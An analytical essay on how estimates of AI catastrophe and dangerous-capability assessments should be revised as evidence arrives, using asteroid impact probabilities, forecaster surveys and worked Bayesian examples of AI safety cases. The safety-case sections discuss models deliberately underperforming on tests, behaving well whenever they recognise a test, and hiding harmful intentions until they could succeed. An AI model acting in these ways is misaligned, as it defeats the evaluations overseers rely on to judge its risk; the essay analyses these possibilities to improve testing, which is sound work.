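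For a risk that recurs, such as a machine breaking down, the amount of evidence also determines how far one new result can move the estimate. Suppose one type of pump has failed 10 times in 10,000 starts, so its chance of failing on the next start is about 0.1%. Another type has never run. Its engineers think there is a 1% chance that it has a design flaw that would make it fail on one start in ten, and that without the flaw it will never fail. Its chance of failing on the first start is therefore also 0.1%.

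If the first pump fails on its next start, its estimate rises to 0.11%. If the second pump fails, its estimate jumps to 10% because the engineers then know it has the flaw. An AI model that has passed only weak tests is more like the second pump, even if its estimated risk is as low as that of a system with a long record.

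## Do estimates of AI catastrophe move in the same way?

Estimates of AI catastrophe can also rise before they fall, but the asteroid cases give little reason to expect them to do either. An asteroid's impact probability falls to near zero because astronomers keep measuring one fixed path until they can tell that it misses Earth. Nobody can measure the risk from AI in that way. Some forecasters think that a catastrophe would require much more capable AI and that such AI will probably arrive, so they should still expect their estimates to rise.

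### What the asteroid pattern depends on

2024 YR4 was already on a path that would miss Earth when astronomers discovered it, but whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about one such decision in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

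The conservation rule still applies to open questions like these. But no observation made today can rule out a decision that nobody has made yet, so more data may not soon bring the estimate close to 0% or 100%.

Human choices also make it unclear what an estimate of AI catastrophe refers to. The published figure for an asteroid is the chance of a collision if nobody deflects it. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) explains why this is the useful figure. If people were certain to deflect a large asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they needn't bother. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable anyway to satisfy customers who want products that follow instructions.

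A warning can therefore help prevent the event it warns about. In the 2026 survey, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If a published estimate of 20% leads governments to act and no catastrophe follows, the outcome doesn't show whether 20% was too high. An estimate that allowed for governments' likely response would have been lower.

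The asteroid pattern also depends on errors shrinking as data comes in. Each new observation of 2024 YR4 narrowed the estimate of the same orbit. A test of an AI model gives information about that model, but within months its developer may release a more capable one with new dangers. Even the uncertainty about when AI will reach a given level can grow. A reader asked the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, whether another year of data would reduce its uncertainty about when AI will automate coding. The group replied that the uncertainty should shrink on average but "could easily go up", because if the expected date moves later, the possible dates spread over more years.

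Asteroid analysts share an error model, so when the three monitoring centres' figures for 2024 YR4 differed in January 2025, they could trace the gap to assumptions about measurement errors. AI forecasters disagree far more, and about more basic things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes discussions among 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

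People can read the same argument and reach very different estimates. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that AI had about a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report but called the number "much too low". Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objected to how the report splits the problem into steps. Carlsmith asks how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe, and Lifland thinks readers would give higher estimates of the risk if asked instead how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

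Even the method of averaging is in dispute. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude, and arrives at about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. If an analyst thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 10%, while the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1.4%. The conservation rule applies to the ordinary average, so an analyst who reports 1.4% should expect the figure to rise, on average, as they learn which risk is right.

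Finally, astronomers can check their error model on thousands of harmless asteroids, but AI forecasters have no set of past catastrophes and near misses to check their estimates against.

### A rise from getting closer to the danger

Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) begins with the observation that many people, including some who had expected AI models to improve, become much more worried when a company releases a better one. If they had really expected the improvement, their estimates should already have accounted for it.

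The essay relies on the same limit as the p/x bound: people should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that their estimate will grow x-fold. This limit is severe for very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once gave an estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million, and later called it too generous. Anyone who holds that estimate should see at most a 0.01% chance of it ever reaching 0.2%. Likewise, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

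Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Imagine someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, this person will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. The estimate today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

The current estimate is 42%, with an 80% chance of rising to 50% and a 20% chance of dropping to 10%. The likely rise is no reason to start higher, because 42% is already the average of those two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

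Carlsmith worries about people who get the 50% wrong while GPT-6 is still an abstraction. The same person might guess that the risk would be only 20% if the model were scary smart, which makes their overall estimate 18%. When the model arrives and is frightening, their estimate jumps to 50%. Carlsmith uses a bet to show how this mistake can lose money. A buyer offers the person $30 now for a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, and the sale goes ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. The person would gladly sell, because the ticket seems worth $20 to them, but once the model is out, the same ticket seems worth $50.

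Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. His report gave a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by 2070 and a 5% chance of catastrophe, which implies a risk of about 8% once such systems exist. But he expected machines that outdo humans in science, strategy and persuasion to scare him much more than an 8% risk would. A summary of the report, *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, notes that a year later he had raised the 5% to more than 10%. By his own rule, he should have thought beforehand that such an increase was at most 50% likely. He considers whether new evidence could justify the change, but accepts that his first estimate may simply have been wrong.

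A predictable rise can also be rational, and Carlsmith gives two examples that he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. In one, you are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign at the one-mile mark and your estimate will rise to 10%, even though you will probably survive.

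The other example is a long car journey planned for three in the afternoon, with a 10% chance that it will be cancelled. As three o'clock approaches and nothing stops the trip, your chance of having an accident today rises slightly. Once you are driving, it falls as less of the journey remains.

In both examples, the danger lies beyond some stage that may never come. If a catastrophe can happen only after that stage,

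P(catastrophe) = P(stage) × P(catastrophe | stage)

Reaching the stage raises the first factor to 1 but doesn't change the second. In the boat, you can infer from a missing sign that there is a waterfall, but not how big it is. The estimate can therefore rise to at most 1/P(stage) times its earlier value, which is 1.25 times for the waterfall and about 1.5 times for Carlsmith's 65%.

An asteroid's impact probability has no such ceiling, and it can rise from 0.05% to near certainty if Earth stays inside the strip. It can also fall to near zero years before the encounter, whereas the boat's passengers feel safe only when they can see how big the waterfall is or are already past it.

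The waterfall example is consistent with the rule that the average estimate over all misses must fall. Among passengers who survive, the estimate drops to zero at the sign for those with no waterfall ahead and rises to 10% for the rest, so the average falls from 8% to about 7.8%.

Carlsmith argues that this pattern can excuse growing worry only if the boat's passengers get no early clues about the size of the waterfall. If they could hear whether it was big or small, their estimates should start moving towards the truth before they arrived. He expects some such clues about AI, though he thinks some dangers might give none. The pattern also excuses only a limited rise. A passenger who jumps to 50% on seeing no sign either was wrong earlier or has learned something else. People who think catastrophe unlikely, but don't believe in any such stage, should generally expect to become calmer over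 time. If their worry grows steadily instead, Carlsmith takes it as a warning that something is wrong with their estimates.

Repeated swings in an estimate are also suspicious. Carlsmith reports that his own worry changes from day to day, and Grace suggested to him that people may be able to keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. Under the p/x bound, an estimate of 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of reaching 30%, and an estimate of 30% has at most a seven-eighths chance of going back to 20%. The probability of ten such round trips is therefore less than half a percent.

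Carlsmith does not think any of this is a reason to stick to an old estimate. Someone who said 0.00002% and now finds 20% more convincing should not keep the lower number just to be consistent. Human estimates of tiny probabilities are rough guesses, and he thinks it is better to admit a mistake than to protect a past self's reputation for careful reasoning.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress estimate the chance of reaching the stage. The longest record of dated forecasts comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the year by which each of them saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives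 some of these dates. Its last row applies the revision in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both dates about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
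| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's older forecasts gave much later dates, roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. Some of the revisions followed new observations. Lifland moved his date ten years closer between 2021 and July 2022, when models did much better than he had expected on two tests, one of them in mathematics. In April 2026 both forecasters revised their dates after coding agents improved faster than they had expected. Other revisions came from the forecasters' own reasoning. Lifland moved his date back two years in July 2025, partly because the group had corrected its model. One forecaster, commenting on the April update, revised his dates simply by "thinking more carefully" and added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". An asteroid's impact probability can also change when analysts reweight old data, but new measurements of its position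 soon show which analysts were right.

The conservation rule applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed date. Medians don't have to obey it, so a median that moves back and forth isn't necessarily a sign of poor forecasting. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 13% chance of arriving in any given year. The median is then always about five years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without AGI, even though the forecaster's view of the world hasn't changed.

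In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They also clarified what their forecasts assume. Some of them had previously ignored the possibility that governments would slow AI, although their published notes implied that they had allowed for it. All the dates now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Like an impact probability that ignores deflection, these forecasts leave out human intervention. The AI Futures Project's list of posts showed no later revision as of 24 November.

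Larger groups have moved in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the first question the panel answered twice. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

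A shift by a whole group doesn't prove that its earlier forecasts were poor, because everyone saw the same news. Specific predictions give a better test. Panellists in the same survey forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours, most of the way to the experts' forecast for the end of the year.

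Forecasters can also expect too much progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses forecasts that were too high, and argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much as a result. It also cautions against inferring too much from benchmark scores. Some people expect rapid gains on benchmarks but still expect AGI to take a long time, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it.

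### Forecasts of catastrophe

Rapid progress would bring the dangerous stage closer, but what happens after that is a separate question. Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to compare over time. The table shows three sets of these forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, all for the period up to 2100.

| Study | Question | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, June–October 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% (medians) |
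| Adversarial collaboration, 22 participants | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Worried group 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI-related deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Experts 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid (medians) |

The table can't show whether worry has grown, because both the questions and the groups differed. The 2022 tournament asked about extinction, while the 2026 panel asked about a catastrophe that most people would survive, so we would expect higher figures from the panel. The tournament had 169 participants, whom Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute count as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The adversarial collaboration chose people because they disagreed. To see how estimates of catastrophe move, a panel would have to answer the same question repeatedly, as the 2025 panellists did for AI's importance.

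Surveys of AI researchers don't supply the missing evidence. The best-known series is the AI Impacts Survey on Progress in AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite criticism that the researchers who choose to answer may differ from those who don't.

The 2026 panel's answers resemble the waterfall. Suppose a forecaster accepts the panel's median estimates for rapid and slow progress and thinks the two are equally likely. The forecaster's overall estimate is 6%. If progress turns out to be rapid, it rises to 10%, although nobody has learned anything new about whether advanced AI can be controlled. If progress is slow, it falls to 2%. The gap is proportionally wider for the period up to 2030, at 1% for rapid progress and 0.08% for slow.

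How much the estimate should rise depends on how the questions describe "slow". *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the slowest of the panel's scenarios for 2030 is already close to AGI. If that is right, the 2% is an estimate for a world in which AI keeps advancing, and it should be lower still if AI really stalls.

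### Can the risk be given a probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore all such estimates. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles AI driving humanity extinct. The extinction of other species and the industrial revolution are little help in judging whether superintelligent AI is possible, or whether people could control it. The second is to deduce the probability from a trusted model of how the world works, but there is no such model for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

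They treat asteroids as the exception. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. This gives the background risk from all asteroids, including undiscovered ones. The probability for a single known asteroid is even more reliable, because it comes from direct measurements of the orbit.

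A good track record wouldn't settle which AI forecasters to trust, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, but rare events make up a tiny part of the record and the penalty for each overestimate is minute. Exposing the difference would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another. Asteroid estimates have a milder form of this problem, since few measurements fall far enough from the predicted position to test the smallest probabilities.

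The tournament's record so far fits this argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, although their median estimates of extinction from AI differed eightfold. The questions due by 2030 may not help much more, because most forecasts of existential risk for that year were so low that its passing without a catastrophe will hardly distinguish them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long run.

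Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published numbers are too high because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, so their initial beliefs may have largely determined their final estimates. A government that took even a 1% risk to billions of lives at face value might feel obliged to halt AI development, but Narayanan and Kapoor think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a number nobody can justify. People also interpret the numbers differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%.

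David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has similar doubts. In an interview on the podcast *Bio(un)ethical*, he argues that existential risks have been overestimated. According to Carlsmith, Thorstad isn't convinced that estimating AI risk makes sense as a method at all. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* places him among the people most reluctant to draw strong conclusions from abstract arguments without directly relevant data.

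Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who reject probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. A reader of their essay added that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Policies should therefore work whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible.

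Hickman also thinks it's useful to watch how a crowd's estimate moves. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. This estimate rose and didn't fall, and it concerned a human decision. But the question had a deadline and a clear answer, and forecasters could draw on Russia's earlier attacks and the troops on the border. The example is better evidence that crowds can forecast geopolitical events than that they can forecast extinction.

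Some writers argue that caution doesn't require a precise probability. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* holds that superintelligent AI is only a matter of time, that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years, and that this is enough to justify caution. A reader objects that the chance for any given decade starts well below 1%, and that only evidence could raise it. The disagreement is about the prior. The centres could have disagreed in the same way about a new asteroid seen on four images, but three more images made the choice of prior almost irrelevant.

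Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that no one can currently show an estimate of AI catastrophe to be calibrated. That weakens very low estimates as much as high ones, since one in five million is a much more confident claim than 1% and has no better track record.

A forecaster's numbers can still be checked for consistency, as Hickman's own example shows. One person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person raises the risk estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because an event with a 1% chance can raise an estimate at most a hundredfold, in this case to one in 10,000. Either the original estimate was too low, or the reaction to the attack is too strong.

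### What would count as a collapse?

An estimate of AI catastrophe could fall sharply for two reasons. Progress might stall, making the dangerous stage seem unlikely to arrive soon, though progress could resume later. Or evidence might show that advanced AI is much less dangerous than people had feared. Carlsmith's examples include great advances in understanding how models work internally, reliable supervision of AI behaviour that humans can't follow, and an absence of deception. To bring the estimate to near zero, as happens with asteroids, such evidence would have to hold for future systems as well as those already tested.

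Few forecasters say in advance what would change their minds. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a post from October 2023, is an exception. Its author expected three to ten significant advances in 2024 in making AI systems behave as intended, and promised to change their view substantially if there were more than ten and moderately if there were fewer than three. If AI agents were still as poor at the end of 2024 as when the post was written, the author would become only slightly less worried, because a lack of good agents in one year is weak evidence about agents a generation or two later.

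How much a quiet year should lower an estimate depends on how likely trouble would have been if the danger were real. Suppose two people both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. One thinks that if AI is on course for a catastrophe, there is a 50% chance of a serious incident in any given year, and otherwise none. After a quiet year, this person's estimate should fall to

(10% × 0.5)/(10% × 0.5 + 90%) = 5.3%

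and after five quiet years to about 0.3%. The other thinks that a dangerous AI would probably hide its intentions until it could succeed, so that the chance of an incident is only 2% a year. For this person, one quiet year lowers the estimate to 9.8%, and five lower it to 9.1%.

The second person must still move a little. Carlsmith recalls someone saying in 2018 that evidence from experience could make them more worried, but only theoretical arguments could make them less worried. This violates the conservation rule, because if an incident would raise an estimate, its absence has to lower it. In Hickman's example, a more worried person starts at 10% and thinks the cyberattack on the power grid is 80% likely. The attack would raise this person's estimate only to 10.2%, and if the period passes without one, the estimate should drop to 9.2%.

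The same is true of predicted dates for powerful AI. Anthropic has predicted it by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%. If the date passes without such a system, anyone who agreed with the 6% estimate will have learned very little, but someone who was 90% sure it would arrive by then should change their views a lot.

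The expert panel's forecasts are consistent with several years passing without a catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, these figures imply about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031. If none had happened by then, the 62% should fall only to about 55%.

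A year without disasters lowers the estimate, but rapid progress in the same year can raise it. Suppose the forecaster at 6% thinks rapid and slow progress equally likely, and the year brings rapid progress but no serious incident. The progress alone raises the estimate to 10%. If a real danger would have had a 50% chance of causing an incident that year, the absence of one then lowers the estimate to 5.3%, slightly below where it started. If that chance was only 2%, the estimate falls only to 9.8%.

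## How should an AI safety case be revised as evidence arrives?

Some narrower questions are easier to test than the overall risk of an AI catastrophe, which nobody can measure the way astronomers measure an asteroid's orbit. One is whether a particular AI model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. For a finished model the answer is already settled, like an asteroid's path, and good tests should move the estimate towards 0% or 100%. AI developers have begun to set out their answers in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

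### Claim, argument, evidence and doubts

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example safety case for the claim that a model lacks the abilities that would make it an unacceptable cyber risk. The argument starts with a list of ways an attacker could use the model, and test tasks stand in for each one. It rests on the assumption that a model able to help with the real attack could also do the tasks. The evidence is the model's results on those tasks under stated conditions.

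A safety case should also state the doubts that could defeat it, which specialists call defeaters. Here, the list of attacks may be incomplete, or the model may have done worse than it could have because the testers used poor prompts and tools. A model might also underperform on purpose. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, one feature that developers' policies share is an intention to run tests that do not underestimate what a model can do.

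A claim can be right even when the argument for it is weak. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

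METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research. A flaw in a safety case therefore doesn't show that the model is dangerous. If the survey is worthless, the estimate should return to what it was before the survey.

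### A flag followed by a pass

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A first test flags 60% of the models that have the ability and wrongly flags 10% of those that lack it. Out of 20,000 models for which 5% is the right estimate, 1,000 have the ability. The test flags 600 of these and 1,900 of the other 19,000. A flag therefore raises the estimate from 5% to 24% (600/2,500), and a pass lowers it to 2.3% (400/17,500).

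The developer then gives the flagged models a more accurate test, which flags 95% of the models that have the ability and 5% of those that lack it.

| Results | Models | Models with the ability | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the first test | 17,500 | 400 | 2.3% |
| Flagged, then cleared | 1,835 | 30 | 1.6% |
| Flagged twice | 665 | 570 | 86% |

The second test clears 73% of the flagged models. For these the estimate goes from 5% to 24% and then to 1.6%, the same shape as the impact probability of 2024 YR4. The averages hold at both steps:

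12.5% × 24% + 87.5% × 2.3% = 5%

26.6% × 85.7% + 73.4% × 1.6% = 24%

Unlike the asteroid's rise, this one comes mostly from test errors. Of the 1,835 models that were flagged and then cleared, 1,805 lack the ability, so the first test flagged them by mistake. The 24% estimate was still right because it allowed for such mistakes.

Models that the first test flags and the second test clears end with a lower estimated probability of being dangerous than models that passed the first test, because the second test is much better at finding the ability. The procedure's weakness is that 400 dangerous models pass the first test and get no further testing. Giving every model the second test would catch 380 of them.

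A shorter way to do the calculation uses odds, which are the chance that the model has the ability divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × P(result | ability)/P(result | no ability)

The starting odds are 1 to 19. The flag multiplies them by 60/10, or 6, and the later pass multiplies them by 5/95, or 1/19. The resulting odds are 6 to 361, a probability of about 1.6%.

### What if the tests are worse than they seem?

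The example assumes that the model stays the same, that the developer knows how often each test is wrong, and that the two tests' errors are independent.

The fall to 1.6% depends heavily on the second test's 95% detection rate. If the test detects only 70% of the flagged models that have the ability, it will clear the other 180, and the estimate after a flag and a pass should be 9%, which is higher than before any testing. The estimate should also end up higher than it started at any other detection rate below about 84%.

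Developers can measure some error rates by training a model to have an ability and hide it, then counting how often testers fail to find it. This method covers only the kinds of hiding the developers thought of.

It matters just as much whether the two tests make independent errors. Suppose some harmless models write attack plans that look convincing but don't work, and both tests flag these models. If the second test wrongly flags 30% of the harmless models that the first test flagged, instead of 5%, a second flag raises the estimate only to 50%.

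Repeating a weak test causes the opposite problem, an estimate that is too low. If five passes on the first test were independent, they would lower the estimate from 5% to 0.09%. But if the test misses the danger because the model isn't given the tools it needs, every repeat will miss it for the same reason, and the estimate should stay at the 2.3% it reached after one pass.

As models improve, tests also become less useful for establishing their limits. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices on an open-ended research task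 and its abilities seemed roughly in line with the existing trend. That inference is reasonable, but it relies more on judgement than it would have if the model had clearly failed the tasks.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that by August, Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer registered gains in ability. If a test flags every strong model, whether or not the model has the dangerous ability, the ratio in the odds formula is 1 and a flag leaves the estimate unchanged. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

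### Before and after the result

Before a test, developers should write down how each possible result would change their estimate. If a flag would raise it from 5% to 24%, a pass has to lower it to 2.3%. If a developer plans to stay at 5% after a pass, its expected estimate after the test is 7.4%, so either the starting figure or one of the planned revisions is wrong. By setting rules in advance, developers can also settle smaller questions before anyone knows whom the answer will favour. For example, Anthropic could have decided how to treat missing survey answers before it saw any.

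When a model passes a test for a dangerous ability, the developer should also report how likely the test was to detect that ability if the model had it. If the estimated probability that the model has the ability is 5% before the test, and the test's false alarm rate is 10%, a pass lowers the estimate to 4.5% when the detection rate is 20%, to 2.3% when it is 60%, and to 0.3% when it is 95%. Readers who learn only that the model passed can't tell these cases apart, just as they can't tell from a low impact probability alone whether it is diluted.

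Restraint is also needed after a flag. When the estimate jumps by 19 percentage points to 24%, the expected value of the next estimate is still 24%, not the 43% that another jump of the same size would give. The next estimate will probably be much lower than 24%. One striking result can easily look like a trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump in ability, at Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The case for a trend came from the company's unreleased models, whose results made that explanation hard to maintain.

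The first flag can be reasonable even if the second test clears the model. Acting on the flags sends 600 dangerous models to the more accurate second test, which catches 570 of them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A fair judgment of that warning depends on the evidence available in August, whatever later tests found.

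Large revisions can look foolish in the same way, but the size of a revision doesn't by itself show that the earlier view was a misjudgment. Mowshowitz writes that people who changed their views a lot after METR's autumn report on AI research at Anthropic must have misjudged the matter earlier. Mowshowitz's better argument is that the evidence was already available. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic's published documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

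### Starting again with a new model

After the flag and the pass, the estimate for the tested model is 1.6%. Suppose its successor has a 20% chance of having gained the ability if the old model lacked it, and will certainly have it if the old model did. The estimate for the successor should start at

1.6% + 98.4% × 20% = 21%

The old tests still contribute to this figure, but most of it comes from the change of model.

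Anthropic's February 2026 report covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so its conclusions did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had taken a more ambitious approach in 2025, arguing that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also hold for future models within a specified scope. This saves work when a new model differs little from the old one, but only if the scope excludes changes that would invalidate the assessment. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists as a limitation that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

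Even a fixed model can become more dangerous when users find better prompts or connect it to new tools. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) propose software that keeps a safety case linked to current data. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where engineers attach measurable indicators to individual claims in the safety case. If an indicator crosses its limit, the software shows which parts of the argument depend on that claim and need review. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the method on a case about cyberattacks. The software can't flag a danger that nobody thought to measure, and they stress that the first version of the argument still has to be right.

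A developer may also revise the claim instead of the estimate. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report concludes that Anthropic's models may give significant help to such people but don't meet the new threshold. The developer may have good reasons for the new wording, but readers can follow the change in risk only if it keeps assessing its models against the old threshold as well as the new one.

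### Should the whole argument get a number?

Researchers disagree about whether to put a probability on a safety case's main claim. In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed methods that calculate confidence in a conclusion from confidence in its parts. They showed that the methods can give implausible results, and found little evidence that any of them would be trustworthy in practice. For example, a method that averaged the scores of ten pieces of evidence could give high confidence when nine were excellent and the tenth was missing, even if the tenth was the only test of the AI's most dangerous ability.

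In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measure can capture confidence. They accept probabilities as one part of the assessment, but also require a logically sound argument, an active search for defeaters and a record of remaining doubts.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies that approach to an argument that an AI model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put a number on confidence, though the attempt improved the safety case. To make the judgements easier to reproduce, they had several language models play a panel of experts who give estimates and revise them over several rounds. This makes the process more transparent, but language models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence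 that the number is right. The paper's method for deciding which defeaters to investigate first may be more useful, because it doesn't require anyone to trust the overall number.

Stating probabilities in words doesn't avoid the problem of combining evidence. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning a model with hidden harmful tendencies across many situations, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim. Anthropic says two of them indicate that such misalignment is "unlikely" and the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

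Whether these lines of evidence add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose the estimated probability of a hidden problem starts at 20%, and each favourable result is half as likely if the problem exists as if it doesn't. Four independent results lower the estimate to 1.5%. But if all four are favourable only because the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, they count as one result and lower it only to 11%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

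Numerical estimates are easiest to defend for single tests, because testers can measure how often a test is wrong. An estimate for the whole safety case also has to account for doubts that no one has measured, so it is better used to check the reasoning than as a final estimate of the risk. In the two-test example, the second test had to detect at least 84% of dangerous models. A developer can act on that requirement without believing that the risk is exactly 1.6%.

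### OpenAI's and Anthropic's practice

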